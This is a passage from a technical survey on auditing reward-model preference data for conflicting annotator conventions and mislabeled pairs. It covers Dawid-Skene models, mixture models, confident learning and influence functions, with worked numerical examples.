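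A similar correction helps with rating scales. Some people rate most responses above 80, and others rarely go above 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a straight line for each person that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. The method then pulls each line toward the average line:

adjusted slope = w × the person's own slope + (1 − w) × the average slope

w = variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of this person's slope)

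A person with few ratings has a large sampling variance, so w is small and their line stays near the average. The offset, which captures how generous someone is overall, is adjusted in the same way. On PRISM, with 1,394 people who gave at least six ratings each, the typical error in predicting a rating on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with the adjusted lines. Compared with the single line, the adjusted lines reduced the error by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on PluriHarms. Most of the gain came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores. The method increased the error with two of three Llama-type models trained to predict coherence ratings.

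The correction left the accuracy on preference pairs at 68.3% because a rising line doesn't change the order of two responses. Differences in scale use are therefore not a conflict of conventions when the same person rates both responses, but they can produce wrong labels when different people do. If a strict annotator gives a good response 60 and a generous one gives a worse response 70, converting the ratings to a preference picks the worse response. An auditor should correct for scale use before converting different annotators' ratings to preferences.

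A falling line would indicate a reversed annotator. After the adjustment, only one of the 1,394 people had a falling line, so hardly anyone in PRISM opposed the reward model's ranking overall. But someone who opposed it on only some kinds of response could still have a rising line, though a flatter one.

### When the conflict affects only some pairs

A single accuracy per annotator can hide a partial conflict, just as a source's overall agreement rate can. Suppose an annotator agrees with the target standard 90% of the time on nine tenths of all pairs, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which offer a choice between a thorough answer and a terse one. Their overall accuracy is

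0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model treats these annotators as slightly careless and gives their votes the same weight on disputed pairs as on any others. If three of them choose the thorough answer where the target standard favors the terse one, the model multiplies the odds for the thorough answer by (0.82/0.18)³, or about 95. Given how these annotators actually label such pairs, their votes should instead multiply the odds for the terse answer by 729.

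Repeated labels and anchor pairs can both expose the problem. When labeling pairs a second time, an annotator who is careless on 18% of all pairs will contradict their first answer 30% of the time, while the annotator with the partial conflict will do so only 18% of the time. On anchor pairs, two annotators who each make independent errors 18% of the time are both wrong on 3% of pairs, but two who share the partial conflict both depart from the target on 9%. Such shared errors violate the model's independence assumption, so they may also show up as a poor fit when four or more people label each pair.

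Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, list several refinements of the Dawid-Skene model. They don't all help with this problem:

- **Item difficulty.** A model called GLAD gives each item a difficulty as well as each annotator a skill. This keeps the model from blaming people for near ties. But difficulty only moves accuracy toward 50%, never past it, so the model would probably treat the disputed pairs as hard.
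- **Skills by topic.** Separate confusion matrices for each topic can reveal the reversal if the topics match the conflict. Ten labels on the disputed pairs would be enough in this example, because an annotator with a true accuracy of 0.82 would get one or none right less than once in 500,000 tries. The same ten labels spread over unrelated topics would show nothing.
- **Correlated annotators.** Some models allow annotators to share errors, so three people with the same habit no longer count as three independent witnesses. This makes the model less overconfident, but it doesn't determine which side follows the target standard.

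Ordinary confusion matrices are less useful for preferences than for medical diagnoses because A and B only name positions on the screen, whereas "fit for surgery" means the same thing for every patient. A matrix with rows for A and B can reveal that an annotator favors the response on the left, but not that they favor long responses. An auditor can fix this by recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter" before fitting the model. An annotator who always likes thorough answers will then have high accuracy in the row where the longer response is truly better and low accuracy in the other row.

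Simulations may also overstate how well these models work. Liao and colleagues found that labeling methods looked more efficient when simulated workers spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong categories than when they had realistic patterns of confusion. Chen and colleagues gave each simulated annotator the same reliability on every pair, so their results don't cover conventions that conflict on only some pairs.

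### RGPO and the assumption of one true preference

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses the Dawid-Skene model to clean preference data. They ran it on the helpfulness labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's labels come from 227 annotators, including domain experts. For HelpSteer2, they used a release of 11,824 pairs that keeps the individual ratings.

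RGPO first infers a true label for each pair and drops the inferred ties. It then gives each remaining pair a training weight that rises with agreement among its annotators, counting reliable annotators more. The weighting is mild, since the formula gives an evenly split pair a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous one 0.88.

An annotator's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, which are the probabilities of answering correctly when A is better, when B is better and when the responses tie. The average reliability in MultiPref was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that most of those below 0.4 had labeled very few pairs.

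These scores are hard to interpret without the full matrices. An annotator who guesses at random scores 0.33, and one who always reverses the true preference but recognizes 90% of ties scores 0.30. An annotator who picks the better response 95% of the time but never declares a tie scores only 0.63. To find reversed annotators, an auditor should check how often each person answers B when the inferred truth is A, and A when it is B.

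HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the record as an annotator, as if one person had given all the first ratings, another all the second, and so on. Reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 across the six positions. Ratings in the first three positions were higher and varied less, and those in the next two differed more between the responses in a pair. The positions therefore carry some information, but each probably combines ratings from many people, since the workforce had about 1,000 members. They can't show whether any individual follows a different convention.

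Ties make up 29.0% of the inferred labels in MultiPref and 31.9% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12.3% and 11.7% under simple voting. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that voting forces a decision on ambiguous pairs. But a model that assumes one true label per pair can also turn a conflict between annotators into a tie. Suppose annotators choose the better response 80% of the time, the worse one 10% and a tie 10%, and on true ties they choose each response 35% of the time. If four annotators split two against two, the probability of their votes is 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 if either response is better and 0.35⁴ = 0.0150 if the true label is a tie. If the three possible true labels are equally common, a tie is the most likely explanation, with a probability of 54%. The calculation is the same whether the four annotators had no real preference or followed two opposite conventions.

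The order of the responses can also affect the inferred labels. In MultiPref, simple voting favored response A in 59.5% of pairs and response B in 28.2%. A model that learns the shares π_t from such data may favor A by about two to one before counting any votes. Swapping the responses in a random half of the pairs before fitting would prevent this.

Huang and colleagues tested the method by training two chatbots on the cleaned data with DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often the chatbots beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

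| Data and algorithm | Llama 3 8B, simple voting | Llama 3 8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5 7B, simple voting | Qwen2.5 7B, RGPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 73.09% | 80.05% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04% | 42.94% | 54.56% | 55.82% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78% | 31.82% | 44.34% | 46.42% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62% | 40.32% | 31.01% | 38.46% |
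| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72% | 38.78% | 47.56% | 48.19% |

Including the uncorrected win rate and another benchmark, Arena-Hard, there were 36 comparisons. RGPO raised the score in 32 of them, 15 significantly, and slightly lowered it in the other four. The largest gains came with SimPO, partly because that algorithm had done badly on HelpSteer2. Training with SimPO on that dataset lowered Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO only raised it to 25.6%.

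Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's Arena-Hard score was 43.7% with simple voting, 46.6% with full RGPO, 45.4% without the training weights and 42.5% with the weights alone. It's less clear whether estimating annotators' reliability matters, or whether dropping contested pairs would be enough. RGPO trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs than simple voting. Huang and colleagues also tried removing labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, which raised the score to 45.2%. That filter removed only 4% of the labels, so a fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with the closest votes. The gains on HelpSteer2, where the model had no data on who gave which rating, also suggest that dropping pairs may account for much of the improvement.

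Huang and colleagues write that their "latent true preference" is only a way to combine conflicting labels and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. The updates nevertheless treat every departure from it as an error. The pairs with the lowest training weights tend to involve creative writing or subjective advice, such as how to keep food warm, where annotators are especially likely to apply different standards. Higher benchmark scores don't establish that the inferred labels on such pairs match the developer's target. An auditor who suspects a conflict should therefore keep the inferred ties for inspection and check whether the same annotators repeatedly agree with each other on them, which is the pattern that models with several standards are designed to detect.

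## Finding groups of annotators with mixture models

In a Dawid-Skene model, annotators who follow a different convention look like annotators who make many mistakes. A mixture model allows for more than one standard by dividing the annotators into a few groups, each with its own reward model. The auditor uses the labels to estimate which group each annotator belongs to, and can then compare each group's standard with the target.

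### Schools of thought

The idea has roots in research on image labeling. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) describes each image by a few hidden features, which might correspond to a bird's beak shape or plumage color. Each annotator has a weight for every feature, a threshold and a noise level, and answers "yes" if the weighted sum of the noisy features exceeds the threshold. One annotator may notice what separates ducks from geese, and another what separates ducks from grebes. The method infers the features and the weights from yes-or-no labels, fitting each in turn while holding the other fixed.

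Welinder and colleagues had 40 people judge each of 200 photos, half showing indigo buntings and half showing the similar blue grosbeaks. Their model identified the species more accurately than majority voting, a Dawid-Skene model or GLAD. They also report that the fitted weights could reveal different "schools of thought" among annotators.

Each bird still has one true species. *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) instead addresses subjective tasks, where several answers are reasonable and workers may form groups around them. Earlier methods measured a worker's reliability against a single gold standard, which such tasks lack. Many preference pairs are also subjective, including the thorough and terse answers about painkillers.

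### The mixture algorithm

A mixture of Bradley-Terry reward models can be fitted with the same expectation-maximization method as a Dawid-Skene model:

1. Start with K reward models that differ slightly, and guess what share of annotators belongs to each group.
2. Use all of an annotator's labels to compute the probability that they belong to each group.
3. Refit each reward model, weighting every annotator's labels by their probability of belonging to that group. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities.
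4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Write ρ_k for the share of group k, and r_k for the scores from its reward model. The probability in step 2 is then

P(annotator is in group k) = ρ_k × the product of σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)) over the annotator's pairs, divided by the sum of this expression over all groups

In the 60/40 pool, annotators choose the answer that their own convention favors 90% of the time. If someone chooses the thorough answer once, the odds that they follow convention A rather than B are

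(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 13.5 to 1

If the annotator chooses the terse answer, the odds are 6 to 1 that they belong to group B. But suppose the next pair has an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, and annotators in both groups choose the accurate one 95% of the time. Choosing the accurate answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so it provides no evidence about the annotator's group. Only pairs on which the groups tend to choose differently are diagnostic. An annotator who labels five diagnostic pairs has a 99% chance of following their own group's convention on at least three. If 15% of pairs are diagnostic, an annotator needs to label about 33 pairs, on average, to see five diagnostic ones.

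This calculation assumes we already know how each group labels, but learning that is the hard part. At the start, we don't know which pairs are diagnostic. If the reward models start out identical, they assign every annotator the same probabilities, and refitting produces K copies of the pooled model.

Suppose instead that one model starts with a 55% probability of choosing the thorough answer, the other starts with 45%, and the groups are assumed to be equally large. Each label for the thorough answer multiplies the odds that the annotator belongs to the first model's group by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. If an annotator chooses the thorough answer on 18 of 20 such pairs, the labels together multiply those odds by (0.55/0.45)^16, or about 25. The next refit then trains each model mainly on the annotators who match it, so the models' predictions differ more.

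With one label per annotator, this process stops after one round, when the models choose the thorough answer 63% and 53% of the time, because together they already reproduce the pooled rate of 58%. More annotators wouldn't help, for the same reason that anonymous labels on a pair can't reveal persistent disagreement.

Patterns across different pairs can sometimes reveal groups of annotators even when annotator IDs are missing. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, without recording who gave each label. A single model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted. A mixture of two models recovered both preferences, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment with simulated annotators who preferred either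 short or long sentences.

An auditor who has annotator IDs could also fit a separate model to each annotator and then group similar models. This works badly when people give few labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, compared the two approaches with 30 simulated users, who each rated 50 clips of a simulated robot as good or bad. They evaluated the groups with a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when users resemble their own group more than the nearest other group.

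| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate model for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| The same, with the features behind users' preferences given | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Groups and reward models fitted together | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Fitting everything together lets similar users share their labels while the groups are still forming. The advantage was largest with five groups.

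### Simulated and real annotators

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of the algorithm for language models. It assigns each annotator to the one group whose reward model best predicts all their labels, instead of giving them a probability for each group. In the tests, GPT-4 simulated 30 annotators per group in each training set, following a different preference prompt for each of the two groups. On all three datasets, the algorithm put every annotator in the right group by the fourth round.

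These conditions were favorable because the groups were the same size, the researchers knew there were two, and language models that follow a written prompt are probably more consistent than people.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on pools with different proportions of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on minority labels |
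|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to bring accuracy for the minority down to chance. The first row also shows that the two groups' labels conflicted on only some pairs. When the groups give opposite labels on a pair, one reward model can match only one of them, so if both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them for the model to score this well on both.

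Results with real annotators are much weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, 2026) studied 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model to represent each person as a list of numbers, then used these lists to divide the people into two groups. A single reward model correctly predicted 52.1% of held-out labels, and the two group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three accuracies are close to chance, so the small improvement is weak evidence that the groups are real.

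The similarities between annotators could also be due to chance. Using eight numbers per person, Shashidhar and colleagues report a highest similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, we would expect about one of the 210 pairs to be at least that similar. When they used 16 numbers per person, they reported different annotators as the most similar, and the highest similarity was 0.45.

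### Weights that depend on the prompt

Annotators may share a standard for some prompts and disagree on others. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, therefore let the mixture weights vary with the prompt:

P(chosen beats rejected) = the sum over k of w_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected))

A small network computes the weights, and the K reward models, called heads, share one language model. The method doesn't use annotator IDs, so its heads represent kinds of labels rather than groups of people.

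Shen and colleagues created the conflict themselves. They took datasets that rate responses on several criteria, made a separate preference label from each criterion, and mixed the labels without recording which criterion each came from. They excluded training pairs on which all criteria agreed. This left 23,500 training examples from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR, a dataset with nine criteria such as clarity and humor. The table shows how well a single reward model and two of the ten RPR heads predicted labels for six of the criteria.

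| Criterion | Single model | Head 4 | Head 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clarity | 47.2% | 100.0% | 28.3% |
| Scientific rigor | 33.3% | 95.2% | 21.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3% | 95.8% | 31.0% |
| Creativity | 68.1% | 33.3% | 90.3% |
| Linguistic creativity | 86.5% | 27.9% | 95.2% |
| Humor | 88.1% | 34.5% | 95.2% |

The two heads learned nearly opposite standards. The single model followed the creative head's standard, and its accuracy on scientific rigor was well below chance.

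MiCRo averaged 92.1% on RPR when scored by its best head for each criterion, compared with 65.9% for the single model. Part of that gain comes from picking the best of ten heads after seeing the test results. An ordinary ensemble of ten heads, scored the same way, reached about 76%. A mixture with fixed weights, like the one in MaxMin-RLHF, reached about 87%, so prompt-dependent weights added only about five points. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo averaged 81.1% and the single model 76.3%, with prompt-dependent weights adding about one point.

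These results show that a mixture can recover conflicting standards from unmarked labels when the conflict is strong and common. In an ordinary pool, the conventions may agree on most pairs, and Shen and colleagues removed many such pairs before training.

### Growing annotator pools

If a mixture helps because annotators follow different conventions, it should help more as a pool includes more annotators. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrefMoE* with people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. PrefMoE combines four reward models, called experts, with weights that depend on the movement. The main baseline, PrefMMT, is the same model with one expert. The researchers used each reward model to train robots and measured how well the robots performed.

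When 100 annotators supplied the labels, the average score on six walking and running tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons constant. PrefMoE and PrefMMT scored nearly the same with 10 annotators, but as the pool grew, PrefMMT's score fell while PrefMoE's barely changed. The mixture helped less on tasks where annotators had little reason to disagree. When the task was opening a door, for example, the single expert succeeded 80.8% of the time and the mixture 74.7%.

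We would expect this pattern if the experts learned different conventions, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did. PrefMoE has no information about who gave each label. It also averages the experts' scores before predicting a preference, so each movement still gets a single score, as in an ordinary reward model.

PrefMoE also handled random errors better than PrefMMT. For every additional 10% of labels that Yuan and colleagues flipped at random, PrefMoE's score fell by about 3.4 points and PrefMMT's by 6.8. Random flips follow no convention, so some of the benefit with larger pools may come from the model's greater flexibility. An auditor therefore can't infer that there are hidden groups of annotators just because a mixture trains a better robot or chatbot.

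### Choosing the number of groups

The algorithm needs the number of groups, K, which the auditor usually doesn't know. The auditor can try one group, then two, then three, and stop when adding another no longer improves predictions for held-out annotators.

Choosing too many groups is usually safer than choosing too few. Shen and colleagues found that RPR accuracy was lower with one or five heads and leveled off with more. Extra heads tended to receive little weight, although they made it harder to learn which head to use for a prompt. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out pairs.

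The results suggest that many of the heads could be merged. Six of the ten RPR heads favor creativity over clarity, three do the reverse, and one does well on both clarity and humor. The five HelpSteer2 heads fall into two sets, one better at predicting helpfulness and correctness and the other better at predicting complexity and verbosity. However, a model with five heads did worse on RPR than one with ten, perhaps because the extra heads gave training more chances to find each standard.

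Other models estimate the number of groups from the data. Moreno, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015) use a Chinese restaurant process, in which each new annotator either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to that group's size, or starts a new one. Their models infer the groups together with a true label for each item, so an auditor would have to replace the true labels with a reward model for each group.

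Sometimes no number of groups is right. If annotators range evenly from a strong preference for brevity to a strong preference for detail, a two-group model will split that range in the middle. The split can still be useful for an audit, but the auditor shouldn't report it as evidence of two separate conventions.

### Groups that mislead

Different starting points can produce different groups, so the auditor should run the algorithm at least ten times and check how often each pair of annotators lands in the same group. The group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next.

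Even a stable group may reflect which prompts its annotators were assigned rather than a difference in their preferences. Suppose everyone prefers short answers to coding questions and long answers to personal ones, but half the annotators saw only coding questions and half saw only personal ones. If the reward models are too simple to learn both rules at once, the algorithm will find two clear groups, one favoring brevity and one favoring detail, even though the annotators don't disagree about any pair. Prompt-dependent weights make such a split even easier, since the model can assign one head to each topic.

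Length can mislead in a similar way. Annotators who value warnings will usually choose longer answers, so their group may appear to have a convention about length. The auditor can check this with pairs of equal length in which only one response has a warning.

Small groups are easy to miss. With two groups, the algorithm favors the split that most improves the overall fit, and dividing the pool in half over a mild difference may improve it more than separating the 5% of annotators who sharply disagree with the rest. A small group also has few labels to train on, so its model can overfit, and its members can be reassigned to other groups in the next round. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each annotator a small weight in every other group. Without that step, average satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users fell from 0.481 to 0.364 in one of four simulated environments,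 and fell slightly in the other three.

At the extreme, one model gets all the weight. Yuan and colleagues saw this happen within 1,000 training epochs unless they penalized uneven use of the experts. MiCRo has a similar penalty, but a strong one can hide a small group by pushing the weights toward equality. With two heads, MiCRo's penalty is 0.25 higher per pair for a 95/5 split on a prompt than for an even split, a large increase compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing. PrefMoE's penalty is only 0.004 higher for the same split. An auditor who suspects a small group can instead start one of the models on the labels of a suspicious vendor, or of annotators who often contradict the anchor set.

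### Checking a group and comparing it with the target

If a group is real, it should help predict the labels of new annotators. To test this, the auditor can set aside some annotators before fitting, use half of each one's labels to assign them to a group, and predict the other half. On diagnostic pairs in the 60/40 pool, the pooled model would predict 58% of labels correctly, and the right group's model would predict 90%. The assignment step is necessary because without it, the mixture also predicts a 58% preference for the thorough answer and does no better than the pooled model.

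Shuffling annotator IDs among labels on the same topic is a useful control. It breaks any link between a person and a convention but keeps the number of labels each person gave on each topic. If the groups predict held-out labels just as well after the shuffle, they probably reflect topics rather than conventions.

Next, the auditor should find the pairs on which the group models most strongly favor opposite responses and read a few dozen of them with their labels. The models may disagree on pairs that only one group labeled, in which case the other group's model is extrapolating beyond its training data. The best remedy is to have members of both groups label the same diagnostic pairs. If their choices don't diverge, the models' disagreement doesn't reflect a real conflict between the groups.

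To compare the groups with the target standard, the auditor can test each group's model on the anchor set, concentrating on diagnostic pairs. The membership formula is less useful here because it only compares the groups with each other. Suppose 60 of 100 diagnostic anchor labels favor the terse answer. The formula then gives extremely high odds for convention B over A, but annotators who follow B choose the terse answer 90% of the time, so the 60% rate shows that the target clearly differs from both conventions.

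As with known sources, the auditor should calculate agreement separately for each kind of pair. To check safety, Shen and colleagues similarly recommend testing every head on datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and disabling any that give unusually high scores to rejected responses. This check uses the safety dataset's convention as the target, so the auditor should first compare that dataset's labels with the anchor set.

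## Searching for single wrong labels with confident learning and related methods

Grouping annotators requires a record of who gave each label, and many pools have none. An auditor can still flag individual pairs whose recorded label gets a low probability from a trained model. Researchers developed this approach to catch slips and processing errors. It usually misses conflicting conventions because the model learns from the same mixed labels, but training the model on different data can help the auditor find them.

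### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method for datasets that sort examples into classes, such as photos of animals. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the fourth, then rotate, so that no prediction comes from a model that trained on the same example.
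2. Calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" among photos labeled "dog".
3. Build a table with the given labels as rows and the probable true labels as columns. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, a photo labeled "fox" with a 0.85 probability of "dog" goes in the row for "fox" and the column for "dog". If a photo reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.
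4. Scale each row to the number of examples with that label. The table then gives an estimate of how often each class is mistaken for each other class.
5. Rank the suspicious examples and remove them, either by taking everything off the table's diagonal or by using the scaled table to decide how many to remove.

Separate thresholds for each class are useful because a model may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's errors are small enough and each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

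They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, after randomly flipping some labels at a different rate for each pair of classes. They also applied it to unaltered datasets, including ImageNet, where they estimated that 645 photos of missiles had the label "projectile". This suggests overlapping categories more than careless annotators. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning found and those that people recognized.

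### One flip rate for preference pairs

A preference pair has two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". The order is arbitrary, so we can enter every pair twice, once in each order. The two classes are then mirror images with the same threshold and the same error rate. Write p for the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded choice, σ(r_c − r_r), when it has not trained on that pair. If the threshold is above 0.5, the whole method reduces to

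threshold t = the average of p over all pairs

flagged: p ≤ 1 − t

confirmed: p ≥ t

estimated flip rate = flagged / (flagged + confirmed)

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the method flags a pair if the rejected response scores at least 0.85 higher than the chosen one. It neither flags nor confirms pairs with closer scores, which keeps most near ties out of the estimate. Northcutt and colleagues compare several ways to rank suspicious examples, but these rankings are all the same for preference pairs. One uses p, and another uses the difference between the two probabilities, 2p − 1, which rises with p.

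A flagged label may not be an error. Suppose annotators share one standard and choose the better response 80% of the time, and the model predicts that probability exactly. The threshold is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the method flags every label for the worse response and estimates a flip rate of 20%. The Bradley-Terry model treats those labels as ordinary variation in judgment.

### Why the method misses conventions

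Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so every preference pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. But a labeling convention flips labels according to what the responses contain. The vendor in the earlier example, who rewards warnings, usually reverses the target's choice when both answers are correct and only one has caveats, and rarely does so on other pairs. A single flip rate is therefore wrong for both groups of pairs. The flip rate in the first group is also above one half, which violates the condition behind the exact-recovery proof.

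The 60/40 pool shows what happens when the model trains on conflicting labels. It predicts a 58% preference for the thorough answer on every disputed pair. Suppose these pairs make up 15% of the pool, and annotators choose the better response 90% of the time on the rest. The threshold is then

0.85 × (0.9² + 0.1²) + 0.15 × (0.58² + 0.42²) = 0.77

Neither 58% nor 42% is extreme enough for the method to flag a disputed pair, whichever answer the annotator chose. If the pool contained only disputed pairs, the threshold would drop to 0.51 and the method would flag every label for the terse answer. About 86% of those labels come from annotators who correctly applied convention B, so a developer who deleted them would impose the majority's convention.

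A more capable model can also hide the conflict by learning each source's convention separately. If the sources have recognizable prompts or formatting, the model can learn to predict, with 90% probability, that the thorough answer is preferred in one source and the terse answer in the other. It then flags only the 10% of labels that depart from their own source's convention. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the training folds contain other pairs from the same source. Holding out a whole source at a time would prevent it, but the model would then learn the standard of the rest of the pool, which may not be the target standard.

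### Comparing flag rates under the target standard

To fix this, the auditor makes the predictions with a reward model trained only on target data, which can be the anchor set or a source that closely matches it. The auditor also calculates the threshold on held-out target pairs, because conflicting labels in the pool would lower it. The auditor then compares how often the model flags labels in different subsets.

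Suppose two vendors each supply 2,000 pairs. In 300 of each vendor's pairs, both answers are correct and only one contains warnings. The target model gives these made-up results:

| Kind of pair | Vendor | Flagged | Confirmed | Neither | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only one answer has warnings | First | 24 | 186 | 90 | 11.4% |
| Only one answer has warnings | Second | 150 | 60 | 90 | 71.4% |
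| All others | First | 136 | 1,164 | 400 | 10.5% |
| All others | Second | 130 | 1,170 | 400 | 10.0% |

The flip rate leaves out the pairs in the "neither" column because a vendor with many near ties would otherwise seem to have fewer errors. To test whether two flip rates q₁ and q₂ differ, with n₁ and n₂ flagged or confirmed pairs and a combined rate of q, calculate

z = (q₂ − q₁) / √[ q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

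For the pairs with warnings, q is 174/420 and z is 0.600/0.048 = 12.5, far larger than chance would produce. For the other pairs, z is −0.4, with a p-value of about 0.70. Across all pairs, the vendors' flip rates are 10.6% and 18.5%, so without this breakdown the second vendor would just seem less careful.

The second vendor's flip rate on pairs with warnings is also well above one half. If half its labels were reversed, we would expect 105 flags among the 210 pairs, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The actual count of 150 is 6.2 standard deviations higher, which random slips can't explain. The target model could be wrong about warnings, but then it should also flag many of the first vendor's labels, unless the first vendor's convention has the same mistake. Anchor labels on a few dozen of the flagged pairs would show whether the model is wrong.

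The same numbers are less useful for finding individual errors. The first vendor's 24 flags are a reasonable list of possible mistakes to recheck, but most of the second vendor's 150 flags probably come from one labeling rule.

### Averaging several reward models

A single reward model's predictions depend partly on randomness in training. To reduce this effect, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

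To check what the average gap measures, the researchers sorted a validation set by it and had GPT-4 relabel the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest gaps. The pairs with gaps near zero look like ties. For example, in one of them a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind the user wants.

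Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance on the validation labels. Either an opposite convention or random errors could cause this. If random errors had reversed a fifth of all labels and the ensemble had found every one, the selected labels would all be backwards, and a model trained on them would learn to prefer the worse response.

The experiment used HH-RLHF's own labels with no added flips, so it can't show how well the method finds random or systematic flips. The ensemble also has the same limitation as confident learning. Its ten models learn from the same mixture of conventions, so they should all reach roughly the same compromise. Yeh and colleagues' committee is more informative in this respect because its eight models had different training data, though none of them necessarily represents the target.

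Wang and colleagues also report that standard methods for noisy labels, which ignore the content of each example, are poorly suited to preferences. Their corrections improved a chatbot's answers to harmful prompts more than those to ordinary requests. The researchers suggest that harmlessness and helpfulness may conflict in the data.

### Influence functions

Instead of checking whether a label is surprising, an auditor can estimate how it changes the reward model's performance on trusted examples. An influence function approximates this without retraining. For training pair i, it is

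influence of i = −(gradient of the validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on pair i)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair slightly more weight would increase the loss on the validation set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made this practical for large reward models by approximating H⁻¹ and compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, after which the influence calculation took a minute and a half.

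Unlike most tests of error detection, theirs reversed labels systematically. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and, in a random fifth, marked the longer response as preferred, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In a second dataset, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor sycophantic responses (ones that flatter or agree with the user). Their trusted examples were 2,629 pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response and 171 in which annotators had preferred the less sycophantic one.

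They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, including the one confident learning uses (the probability of the recorded label), reached about 0.6. We would expect this result if the reward model had partly learned the bias from the flipped labels.

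The choice of trusted examples matters more than their number. Fifty were enough to detect the flips, but the AUC for length fell to 0.62 when the examples came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF. Pairs in which the shorter response won also worked better than the full validation set. However, such a set favors brevity by design, so a correct label for a longer and better response can also appear harmful. On the original HH-RLHF labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs ranked most harmful to be mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 mislabeled in a random sample of 100. The method therefore produces a useful list for review, but an auditor shouldn't flip every label on it.

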